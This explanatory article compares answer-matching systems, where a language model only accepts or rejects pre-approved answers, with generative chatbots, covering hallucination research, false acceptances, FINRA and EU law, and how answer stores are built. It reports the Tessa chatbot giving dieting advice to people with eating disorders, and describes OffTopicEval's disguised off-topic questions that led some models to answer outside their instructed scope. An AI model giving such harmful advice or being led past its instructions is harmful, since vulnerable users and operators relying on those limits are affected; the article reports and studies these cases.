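# Using language models to match questions to approved answers instead of writing replies

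## What answer matching is and how it differs from a chatbot that writes

Answer matching is a way to build a question-answering service in which a language model never writes the reply. Staff write or check a collection of question-and-answer pairs in advance, called the answer store. When a user asks a question, a search finds the stored pair that looks closest, called the candidate, and a language model acting as judge accepts or rejects it. If the judge accepts it, ordinary software sends the stored answer word for word. If the judge rejects it, the user gets the fallback, which is a fixed reply such as "I can't answer that" or a transfer to a person. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, describe "learning to match", the older research field behind this design, as having the same constraint that the system must either return an exact answer that a human has verified or refuse.

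Answer matching appeals to banks, health services and public bodies, partly for legal reasons. The alternative is a chatbot that writes each reply from scratch.

### How a language model writes a reply

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. No step in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true, so the model can write a fluent sentence that gives a withdrawal fee as 3% when it is actually 2%.

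A generation hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model composes in this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave confident but wrong expansions, one of which was an investment fund.

Their explanation distinguishes rules from one-off facts. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. A birthday follows no such pattern, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to this research, compares predicting one to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's date of birth, which no amount of computing power would make reliable.

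Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the language model into a classifier. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Build a test that is half valid text and half randomly chosen errors, and label a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share of labels that come out wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the share of errors among the texts that the model generates. Then

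err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. |V|/|E| shrinks when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep low. So where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, a pretrained model must produce false ones. The researchers also show that, in a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A bank's charge for a particular kind of card is more like a birthday than a spelling rule, because it is hard to infer from general patterns.

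Later training removes many of these errors, but most of the usual tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the remaining 52%, so it scores lower than o4-mini when only correct answers count.

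Models have since become much better at declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, the highest accuracy is 68%, and the lowest hallucination rate, from a different model, is 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, so a model that answered half the questions correctly and had a 4% rate would be wrong on 2% of all questions. The test covers general knowledge and doesn't measure a bank's or a clinic's chatbot, but the results suggest that models now invent answers less often, though they still do it sometimes.

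### One question through three designs

Suppose a bank customer writes, "I'm off to Norway on Friday. What will you charge me for taking out cash with my debit card?" The bank charges £2.50 per withdrawal.

| Design | What goes into the model | What the model returns | Who last checked the words the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | The question | The reply | Nobody |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The question and passages from the bank's documents | The reply | Nobody; staff checked the passages |
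| Answer matching | The question and one stored pair | Accept or reject | The staff who approved the stored answer |

In free generation, the model writes the reply itself, based on the text it was trained on. That text included the fee pages of many banks, so the model is likely to give a typical fee, such as "We charge 2.99% of the amount you withdraw." This reply is false, even though it is fluent and sounds like the bank.

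In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches passages, here the bank's page on using cards abroad, and the model receives them with an instruction to answer from them. The model will usually copy the right figure, but it may also add a false claim, as in "You'll pay £2.50 per withdrawal, and nothing at our partner banks' machines." The page contains the £2.50 fee, but the model made up the exemption for partner banks, and a customer has no way to tell which part is made up.

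Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured this kind of error on deliberately difficult material. They wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and used a second model to generate natural follow-ups. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. Except on the programming questions, where citations are rare, an automated system then fetched the cited sources, in full text where needed, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Some failures paired a real source with invented content. For example, one answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions must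 have answers that do not change over time.

This evidence applies only indirectly to a bank. Fan and colleagues looked for obscure questions, the search covered the open web rather than a few hundred approved pages, and newer models have come out since. A well-kept RAG system answering routine questions should do far better than 30%. But in both cases, a passage in the model's input makes a faithful reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

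With answer matching, the search compares the customer's message with the stored questions and returns the pair headed "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad with a debit card?" The judge receives the message and the pair, and returns "accept". The software then looks up the answer and sends it: "We charge £2.50 for each cash withdrawal you make outside the UK with a debit card." This answer doesn't mention Norway or Friday, and a chatbot that writes its replies would have sent a more gracious one.

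An answer-matching system can't send invented text, even if its judge performs badly. Suppose the store holds the pairs (q₁, a₁) to (q_N, a_N) and the search returns pair i for a new question q. In Hong and colleagues' formulation, the system estimates the probability that pair i fits q, sends aᵢ if that probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sends the fallback. The user therefore receives one of N + 1 texts, all of which existed beforehand. Even if the judge malfunctions and returns an essay instead of a verdict, the software has only those texts to send. Bank of America (2025) reports that Erica, its customer assistant, has a library of more than 700 responses, which one person could read in full, whereas nobody could read everything a generative model might write.

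The guarantee covers only authorship, so an approved answer can still be wrong or out of date. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives a sense of which mistakes matter in public information. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the recurring faults included old information presented as current and rules from one UK nation presented as if they applied in all four. A matching service can make the first mistake when nobody has updated the stored answers, and the second when it sends an answer written for England to someone in Scotland.

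### The right answer to a different question

If the customer asks about a credit card instead, the search may well return the debit card pair again, because the two questions differ by only one word. If the judge accepts that pair, the customer reads that a withdrawal costs £2.50, when the bank charges 3% on credit cards plus interest from the first day. The reply is approved and true, but it is about debit cards. An attentive customer might notice the phrase "with a debit card", but couldn't detect the mistake from the reply if the approved answer said only "£2.50 per withdrawal".

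The same mistake is more dangerous in a clinic. A patient might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the system might match the question to an approved answer about paracetamol that begins "Yes". Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so a clinician would have answered differently.

Sending an approved answer that does not fit the question is a false acceptance. Hong and colleagues call it "judgment hallucination", a slightly misleading name, since the model has not written anything. Two years earlier, *Expanding Chatbot Knowledge in Customer Service* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author, credited retrieval from a store of approved pairs with "zero hallucination". That is correct for invented text, but it leaves out false acceptances, such as sending a customer an approved answer about the wrong card.

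The inequality above, which puts the rate of generated errors at roughly twice the rate of misjudged texts or more, doesn't show that judging is easier than writing in a matching service. The bad examples in that proof are errors drawn at random, most of which are easy to spot. A judge in a matching service sees only candidates that a search has selected for their resemblance to the question. On a benchmark that Hong and colleagues built from such near misses, five small open models, each working alone, accepted on average about half of the candidates they should have rejected.

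### Four outcomes, and how to count them

For questions with one right answer, OpenAI sorts a model's responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A matching service also needs to separate necessary abstentions from unnecessary ones, because someone with access to the approved answers can check whether any of them fit the question.

| | The candidate fits the question | The candidate does not fit |
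|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Right answer sent | Wrong answer sent (false acceptance) |
| **Judge rejects** | Wrongly declined (false rejection) | Rightly declined |

A false rejection sends the user to a phone queue with a question that the store could have answered, while a false acceptance misinforms the user, who may well be satisfied with the answer. A service can eliminate false rejections by accepting everything, or false acceptances by rejecting everything, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

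The table does not show one kind of failure, in which the search returns the wrong pair even though the right one is in the store. The judge correctly rejects the wrong pair, so the user gets the fallback instead of the approved answer. A better judge would not help, because the error is in the search.

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer rather than the fallback. A service that receives 1,000 questions might answer 600 correctly and 30 wrongly, rightly decline 320 and wrongly decline 50. Its coverage would be 63%, because coverage includes wrong answers. The 30 wrong answers, or false acceptances, are 3% of all questions, 4.8% of the answers sent, and 8.6% of the 350 cases in which the candidate did not fit. A report could call any of these percentages "the error rate". Hong and colleagues use the last one, which is the highest of the three here.

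Operators' own figures need the same care. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* reports that the assistant's version for corporate clients handles about 43% of inquiries without a person, which is close to a coverage figure. For the consumer version, Bank of America states that more than 98% of users find the information they need. The first figure counts corporate clients' inquiries, while the second counts consumer users and doesn't separate those who got no answer from those who got a wrong one. That distinction matters to the bank, whose technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, told American Banker that giving customers wrong information 2% of the time would be unacceptable, and gave this as a reason for keeping large language models out of Erica.

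### Matching before language models

Systems that return stored answers are about thirty years old. According to *MFAQ* (2021), a paper on a multilingual collection of frequently asked questions (FAQs), the FAQ-Finder system of the mid-1990s matched users' questions to the FAQ lists of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. It scored shared words, giving rare words more weight, and used WordNet, a hand-built network of related words, to match questions that were worded differently. It compared users' questions only with the stored questions. In 2004 Tomuro and Lytinen also included the stored answers in the comparison.

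Researchers have classified methods by those two comparisons ever since. *Effective FAQ Retrieval and Question Matching With Unsupervised Knowledge Injection* (Tseng, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes the main approaches as measuring how similar the user's question is to a stored question, how relevant the stored answer is to the user's question, or both. Comparing questions is more direct when the wording is close, but comparing the user's question with stored answers can help find a match when nobody has phrased the question that way before.

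Neural networks took over the scoring during the 2010s. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) traces their use on FAQs from convolutional networks in 2016 to BERT, a model built for analysing text, in 2019. In *FAQ Retrieval using Query-Question Similarity and BERT-Based Query-Answer Relevance* (2019), Sakata, Tanaka and colleagues used a conventional search engine to compare questions and trained BERT to predict whether an answer suited a question. They trained it on the stored question-answer pairs, so they did not have to label data by hand. A single FAQ page had too few pairs, so they added some from similar pages.

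Meanwhile, researchers were training models to match texts. Some models, from 2014 on, turned each text separately into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Others, from 2016, compared the two texts piece by piece before scoring them. Both kinds produced a score, and a service had to choose a similarity cutoff above which it would send the answer. Hong and colleagues object that such systems miss differences of intent between questions on the same topic, as in the example of the two bank cards. They replace the score with a language model's judgment, based on the question, the candidate and supporting documents, but keep the store and the fixed replies.

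Matching without a large language model is still widely used. Bank of America's *Get the answers you need*, a help page for customers, explains that Erica selects the most likely match from a pre-defined set of answers, uses neither generative AI nor large language models, and can connect the customer to a specialist when it has no good answer. Customers often make the final match themselves. American Banker reports that roughly 40% of the time, people start by typing a question, get a list of common questions and pick the one that seems closest. The bank has been more willing to use generative AI in tools for its employees. CIO Dive reported that in July 2026 the bank added it to EricaAssist, which advises employees while they deal with customers.

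## Why regulated services restrict what a model may say

Banks and health services have two main reasons to approve answers before a user sees them. An organisation is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells people, and a fixed set of answers is easier to check. Hong and colleagues go further and claim that regulation mandates human validation, which is true of some messages from US brokers. Other US brokerage rules, and the EU's law on medical devices, allow a model to write to users if the firm can supervise or test the results and takes responsibility for mistakes.

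### Liability for a chatbot's mistakes

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, a policy stated on a page linked from the reply. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused a partial refund.

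Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

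The decision doesn't show that a language model wrote the false reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the reply could equally have been a stored answer that was wrong or out of date. A matching service that stored the same text would have sent it word for word, and the airline would have been just as liable under the tribunal's reasoning.

### When brokers need approval in advance

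The clearest requirement for prior approval comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a suitably qualified supervisor, to approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The exceptions cover much of what a question-answering service would send.

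| Written message from a broker | Must a principal approve it before use? |
|---|---|
| Reaches more than 25 retail investors in 30 days and recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products | Yes, in most cases |
| Reaches as many people but neither recommends nor promotes anything | No, but the firm must supervise it as it does correspondence |
| Appears in an online interactive forum | No, but the firm must supervise it as it does correspondence |
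| Reaches 25 or fewer retail investors in 30 days ("correspondence") | No, but the firm needs written procedures for review |

FINRA says in its guidance that a message that only explains facts about an individual retirement account, for example, needs no prior approval. A broker's answer store would probably contain many texts like this, plus some that promote an account or a fund and do need a principal's approval. The rule does not cover ordinary banking, such as a question about card fees.

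According to FINRA, chatbot messages can fall under its existing categories of correspondence or retail communications, depending on their content and how many people receive them. A stored answer sent word for word to thousands of customers is a retail communication, so if it promotes a product, a principal must approve it first. A reply that a model writes for one customer looks more like correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards. If FINRA applied its definitions this way, replies written by a model would face a lighter approval rule than stored answers.

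The firm is responsible for the content, and FINRA applies the same standards whether a person or an AI system produced it. One standard is that a statement must not mislead in the context in which the firm makes it. Matching a question to the wrong approved answer could therefore breach the rules even if a principal had approved that answer, because the principal never saw the customer's question.

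The record-keeping rules suit a store of approved answers. For each retail communication, a firm must keep a copy and record the dates of first and last use, who approved it, and when. A matching service can keep one entry for each stored answer, along with a log of which customer received which answer. A service that writes its replies creates new text to keep and review in every conversation.

Prior approval also lets many faulty texts through. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that in staff reviews from 2023 to 2025, 10% of the 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use did not comply with the standards. Of the 4,501 filed before first use, 24% did not comply. That group included 1,295 from firms in their first year, of which 69% did not comply. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so all of these texts should already have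 passed a human check. Many of them concerned funds and other investment products, which have detailed disclosure rules, so the error rate for simple factual answers may be much lower.

The same notice proposes to drop the general requirement for prior approval. Each firm would decide which retail communications a principal must approve in advance, considering factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message seems tailored to an individual. It would have to train its staff and monitor messages sent without approval. FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. Firms would remain responsible for the content and could still choose to approve everything first. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. If FINRA adopts the proposal, prior approval, the rule that best supports Hong and colleagues' claim, will largely be left to each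 firm.

### Health chatbots under EU law

EU law on medical devices focuses on what a product is for. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examined how that law would apply to a chatbot for stroke survivors who have gone home from hospital. Design researchers listed the choices a developer would face, and four legal scholars reviewed the analysis over three rounds. Their conclusions are an expert reading of the law, and regulators might disagree with some details.

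Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The researchers compare this to a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if the maker intends it for holding down a patient's tongue. Similarly, "take a daily walk" is wellness advice in a general app, but may count as therapy if a chatbot gives it to stroke survivors to help them recover movement.

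Approving the answers in advance does not exempt a service from medical device law. A chatbot that explains what aphasia is works like a health library and usually isn't a medical device. A chatbot that answers "Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication?" probably is one, even if a doctor wrote every word of the answer, because the reply bears directly on the patient's treatment.

Medical software falls into four classes. Makers can certify class I devices themselves. From class IIa upwards, they need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an independent organisation called a notified body. Software is class IIb if its errors could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

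To have a chatbot certified as a medical device, its maker has to show that it is safe and works, so how it produces its answers matters. Before launch, clinicians can review every possible reply from a bot that follows if-then rules, but they can only test samples from a model that writes freely. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model that had been certified as a medical device. They also cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots, none of which had approval from regulators in the EU, the US or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts.

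Answer matching falls between these designs. Marsfeldt and colleagues classify it as retrieval-augmented generation, which they define broadly enough to include systems that find an answer in an approved collection and use a language model only to match it to the question. The maker can trace each reply to its source, so clinicians could approve the stored answers one by one. But the maker must also validate the search and the matching, which includes testing how often the system gives an approved answer to the wrong question.

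A better judge could also create a legal problem. People often mention their health in their questions, and the researchers suggest that a general information service may stay outside the medical device rules if it can guarantee that such details don't shape its replies. But a judge that rejects an answer about paracetamol because the user takes blood pressure tablets is using those details. By that reasoning, a judge that prevents false acceptances this way could make the service look more like a medical device. The service would also be processing health data, which brings duties under EU data protection law.

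### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies separately, and whether it covers a bot depends on the technology. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a bot that uses only if-then rules falls outside the Act, even if it is a medical device, but adding language processing or machine learning brings it under the Act. A service that uses a language model to match questions to approved answers is therefore subject to the Act, even though the model never writes to the user.

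A service's legal duties depend on what it does. For most chatbots, the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. A medical device in class IIa or above is automatically "high-risk", so its maker must also manage risks, keep logs, show that it is accurate and secure, and arrange for human oversight. Public services could face the same duties if they give legal advice. The answer to "When can I drive again after my stroke?" depends partly on local law, and Marsfeldt and colleagues think a chatbot giving advice tailored to the person would probably be high-risk. A general statement of the driving rules would carry less risk, which may be a reason to use a stored answer.

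The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### A certified device that writes its answers

EU regulation does not rule out generated text in medicine. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors, received class IIb certification in 2025. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from a German technology association that helped with the approval, calls it the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive that certification. Prof. Valmed searches a database of validated medical sources and writes an answer with references, which is standard retrieval-augmented generation. Doctors are better able than patients to check those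 references, so the approval is weak evidence that a similar chatbot for patients would be certified.

Prof. Valmed's certification did not mean that doctors made better diagnoses with it. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked through three difficult cases with or without the tool. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with the tool and 35.0% without it, but they took 94 seconds per case with it instead of 206.

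The confidence of physicians who used Prof. Valmed also rose more than their accuracy. Before using it, they were right in 22% of cases, with an average confidence of 39%. Afterwards they were right in 33%, with an average confidence of 57%. The researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance on the tool. Only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology, and specialists might have been harder to mislead. But the results still give hospitals reason to be cautious about relying on doctors to catch a model's mistakes.

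### How Tessa began to write its own replies

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was supposed to use only approved text. Clinical researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and gave it a limited set of prewritten responses. One of the researchers, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, told a reporter that by design "it couldn't go off the rails".

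Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to suggest losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

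Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative feature to the scripted bot. It said it had introduced this "enhanced question and answer feature" the year before, in a systems upgrade, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed to the change. Fitzsimmons-Craft reviewed Maxwell's conversation and thought Tessa had been generating unscripted replies with AI, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

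An earlier complaint may have had a different cause. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with "healthy" ones such as fruit. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that this text was scripted rather than written by generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, the approved text had contained a harmful answer until a user complained.

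The main failure was a lack of control over the software. A service can guarantee that it sends only stored text as long as nobody adds another way to produce replies. The charity says a supplier added one without its knowledge. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA warned financial firms about this risk, reminding them that its rules also apply to generative AI from outside suppliers, including features embedded in products they already use.

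### Why not just tell the model to stay on topic?

A cheaper alternative to an answer store is to let the model write but instruct it to answer only certain kinds of question. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 21 assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for medical appointments, each with written instructions on what to answer and what to refuse. They asked 50 suitable questions per assistant and 3,351 factual questions from unrelated subjects, such as mathematics. They also used a language model to disguise each unrelated question as part of the assistant's job, such as by wording a mathematics problem as a scheduling query for an appointments assistant.

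| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% |

These results are for questions in English. The best models almost always stayed within their instructions, while some of the others answered most of the disguised questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading ones have improved since. Smaller models are still relevant because a service that answers millions of routine questions has good reason to use a cheap one.

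Adding a reminder of the instructions after each question helped some models more than others. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of the suitable ones. GPT-5's refusals rose only from 63% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused far more of the disguised questions, but it accepted only 57% of the suitable ones, down from 97%.

Lei and colleagues mention the Air Canada case as an example of the liability at stake. But Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its fares, a question well within the chatbot's scope, and got a false answer, so better refusal of unrelated questions would not have prevented the error.

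A matching service can only reply with answers from its store. A bank's store has no answer to a mathematics problem, so at worst the service replies with something irrelevant about banking. The more serious risk is a false acceptance, where the service matches a banking question to the answer for a similar but different one. OffTopicEval does not test for this.

### The case against restriction

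A service that sends only approved text will turn some people away, which can also do harm. Tessa's original version was safer than the one that gave dieting advice, but less able to help. WMAR reports that two small studies found that it reduced concerns about weight but was "limited in understanding and responding appropriately". NEDA had promoted it while closing a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the previous year, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders*. A scripted bot could not have replaced the helpline's staff for many of those people, even if it had never said anything harmful.

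Restriction also has drawbacks in finance. FINRA expects that easing its approval rules could give investors more specific information sooner and help them find products that suit their needs. It accepts that some communications would receive less oversight, but does not expect investors to lose material protection, because firms would still be responsible for what they publish.

Declining to answer can also create legal risk. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider chatbots that give patients a standard questionnaire with an item about suicidal thoughts. A paper form could take weeks to reach a clinician, so nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot replies at once, and if it does not address a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, its maker could be in breach of the medical device rules or liable under national law for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. But if it alerts a clinician automatically,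 it probably becomes a class IIb medical device. The researchers' simplest solution is to follow the sensitive question with a standard message telling people where to get help, which generally would not make the chatbot a medical device. A matching service could use a similar message in place of its usual fallback, but it would first have to recognise that a user was at risk, and people do not always say so directly.

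## Building and maintaining the store of approved answers

In a service that sends only approved answers, people must decide which questions to cover, write the answers, and withdraw them when the facts change. The fullest account of this work in a matching service describes Jennifer, a COVID-19 chatbot that volunteers ran in 2020. Much of the other evidence is indirect, because it comes from chatbots that use a curated store to write their own replies.

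### Choosing the questions

An organisation's call and chat logs show what people ask, but people word the same question in many ways. The usual way to group the questions is to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and put sentences with similar numbers together. This can split one question into several groups when the wording varies. It can also merge different questions that look alike, such as those about debit and credit card fees. Staff who trusted the merged group would then write one answer for both.

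Hong, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Dial-In LLM*, used a language model to check the groups. Their sentences came from more than 100,000 Chinese customer service calls in banking, telecoms and insurance. Software grouped the sentences several times, into a different number of groups each time. A model read 20 sentences from each group and marked the group "good" if the sentences shared one intent and "bad" otherwise. The software chose the grouping with the highest ratio of good groups to bad ones, kept its good groups, and repeated the process on the remaining sentences. Another model then named each group, for example "inquire-insurance".

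Models matched human judgments much more often when they labeled groups good or bad than when they rated them from 1 to 4. The best model's good-or-bad labels matched the human ones for 97.5% of 480 new groups. When the researchers trained models to give ratings, the best one matched the human ratings for 65% of 200 groups.

The resulting groups are only a draft. When the researchers used them to train a classifier to recognise the intent of new sentences, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier trained on groups from a standard method. Staff also have to decide which groups need an answer. Human annotators found 1,507 intents in the calls, but 622 were general exchanges, such as giving a location, that had little to do with the companies' products.

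### Writing and approving the answers

Volunteers for the Jennifer chatbot started from lists of frequently asked questions published by bodies such as the World Health Organization. The chatbot used a trained matching model, rather than a language model as judge, to look for similar stored questions. Depending on the model's confidence, the chatbot sent the stored answer or suggested related questions.

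*Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes how an answer was added to the store. A curator with verified expertise, such as a virologist, researched the question and wrote an answer with links to its sources. A helper checked it, made it easier to read and added other phrasings of the question. A tester then tried the new entry in a trial version of the chatbot. Administrators checked the science and the language, and the same administrator could not do both checks on one entry.

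Testers also had to check that a new entry did not match questions meant for an older one. They asked each new question in up to five ways, but nobody could retest the whole store by hand. One volunteer suggested that the software treat each stored pair as a test case and rerun them all after every change. A bank could do the same with its phrasings, since it knows which answer each one should return.

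By the end of August 2020 the volunteers had created more than 10,000 pairs. Users asked only 2,982 questions in those six months, and Jennifer answered 76% of them, so even a large store can leave many questions unanswered. The 76% includes any answers that did not fit the question.

A language model could draft the answers instead. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) presents a system that automatically builds a store for contact-centre chatbots that write their own replies. It reports accuracy above 90% on information-seeking questions in tests on 20 companies. In a matching service, staff would still have to check every draft, because the service would repeat any mistake they missed.

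### Attaching many phrasings to each answer

The search finds an answer more easily if the store holds many phrasings of the question. *Expanding Chatbot Knowledge in Customer Service*, by Hong and colleagues, studies a bank chatbot with more than 3,000 question-answer pairs in Chinese, each with an average of about 40 human-written phrasings. Writing roughly 120,000 phrasings by hand is a lot of work, so the researchers wanted a language model to write them.

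They compared three ways of asking for new phrasings:

- **One-to-one generation** gives the model the stored question, q, and asks for one rewording. Each request is independent of the others, so the results tend to repeat one another.
- **Batch generation** asks for a whole list at once. Each new phrasing then depends on the earlier ones, which discourages repetition.
- **Answer-informed generation** also asks for a list, but gives the model the stored answer, a, as well as the question.

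In the answer-informed method, the probability of a list of L phrasings is

P(q₁, …, q_L | q, a) = P(q₁ | q, a) × P(q₂ | q, a, q₁) × … × P(q_L | q, a, q₁, …, q_L₋₁)

Batch generation uses the same formula without the variable *a*. The researchers trained a small open model, ChatGLM2-6B, on examples in each format to produce lists of 20 phrasings that people had already matched to the same answer.

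One of the bank's stored questions is how long it takes to process a certificate. The answer is two hours for an electronic certificate and three to eight working days for a paper one. Given this answer, the model wrote "Can an electronic certificate be issued today?" and "How many days does it take to issue a paper certificate?" The stored question mentions neither kind of certificate, so a model that saw only the question would have been unlikely to write these.

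Five business experts then checked phrasings for 15 new questions from the chatbot's recent records. They accepted a phrasing if it was well formed, relevant to the original question and answerable with the same stored answer.

| Method | Share of phrasings accepted |
|---|---|
| SimBERT, an older model for rewording sentences | 18.3% |
| One-to-one generation | 37.9% |
| Batch generation | 45.0% |
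| Answer-informed generation | 84.0% |

Fifteen questions is a small sample, and phrasings of the same question are likely to succeed or fail together. The gap between 37.9% and 45.0% could easily be chance. The jump to 84.0% is less likely to be, because the answer also raised the acceptance rate in further tests on public telecoms, loan and legal questions. It did so in all nine comparisons (three models on three subjects), by 20 to 42 percentage points. These models are now several generations old, and a current one might do better than they did without the answer.

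A team that chose its method by automatic score alone could have picked the worse one. The researchers also computed a score for how closely the generated phrasings resembled human-written ones. On the bank's data, the two batch methods scored almost the same. On the public data, adding the answer lowered the score every time, even though the experts accepted more phrasings.

*Augmenting Compliance-Guaranteed Customer Service Chatbots* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this research, reports that 92% of a deployed chatbot's users were satisfied, an 18% improvement over the store without the added phrasings. This figure is the team's own and doesn't show how many of those users received the right answer.

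At this stage the language model writes only questions, and it works offline, so staff can check them before the service uses them. A bad phrasing can't put invented text in front of a customer, but it can cause a false acceptance by leading the search to the wrong answer. For example, batch generation produced "I applied for the certificate, why haven't I received it yet?" as a variant for an answer that gives the normal processing times. That answer wouldn't help a customer whose certificate is two weeks late.

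With 20 new phrasings for each of 3,000 answers, staff would need about 170 hours to check all 60,000 at ten seconds each. They could skip the check and rely on the judge to catch bad matches later, but then more misleading candidates would reach the judge. In RAL2M, Hong and colleagues deliberately loosened the same generation method to produce near misses for testing judges.

### Choosing which phrasings to keep

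Many phrasings are nearly identical, and each one takes up storage and slows the search. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest generating more than necessary and keeping a varied subset. They measure the distance in meaning between each pair of phrasings, then look for the subset with the largest total distance among those that fit a budget, such as a maximum number of phrasings.

A greedy method builds the subset one phrasing at a time, always adding the one with the largest total distance from those already chosen. Suppose a bank wants to keep three of these four phrasings, where 0 means identical in meaning:

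| Phrasing | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad with a debit card?" | | | |
| B. "How much does it cost to take out cash abroad with a debit card?" | 0.1 | | |
| C. "Will I pay a fee at a cash machine in Spain with my debit card?" | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| D. "debit card euros from ATM how much" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the method starts with A, it next adds D, which is the furthest from A. B would then add 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 to the total, and C would add 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The method picks C and leaves out B, which is almost a copy of A. The total is 1.8, the highest of any three.

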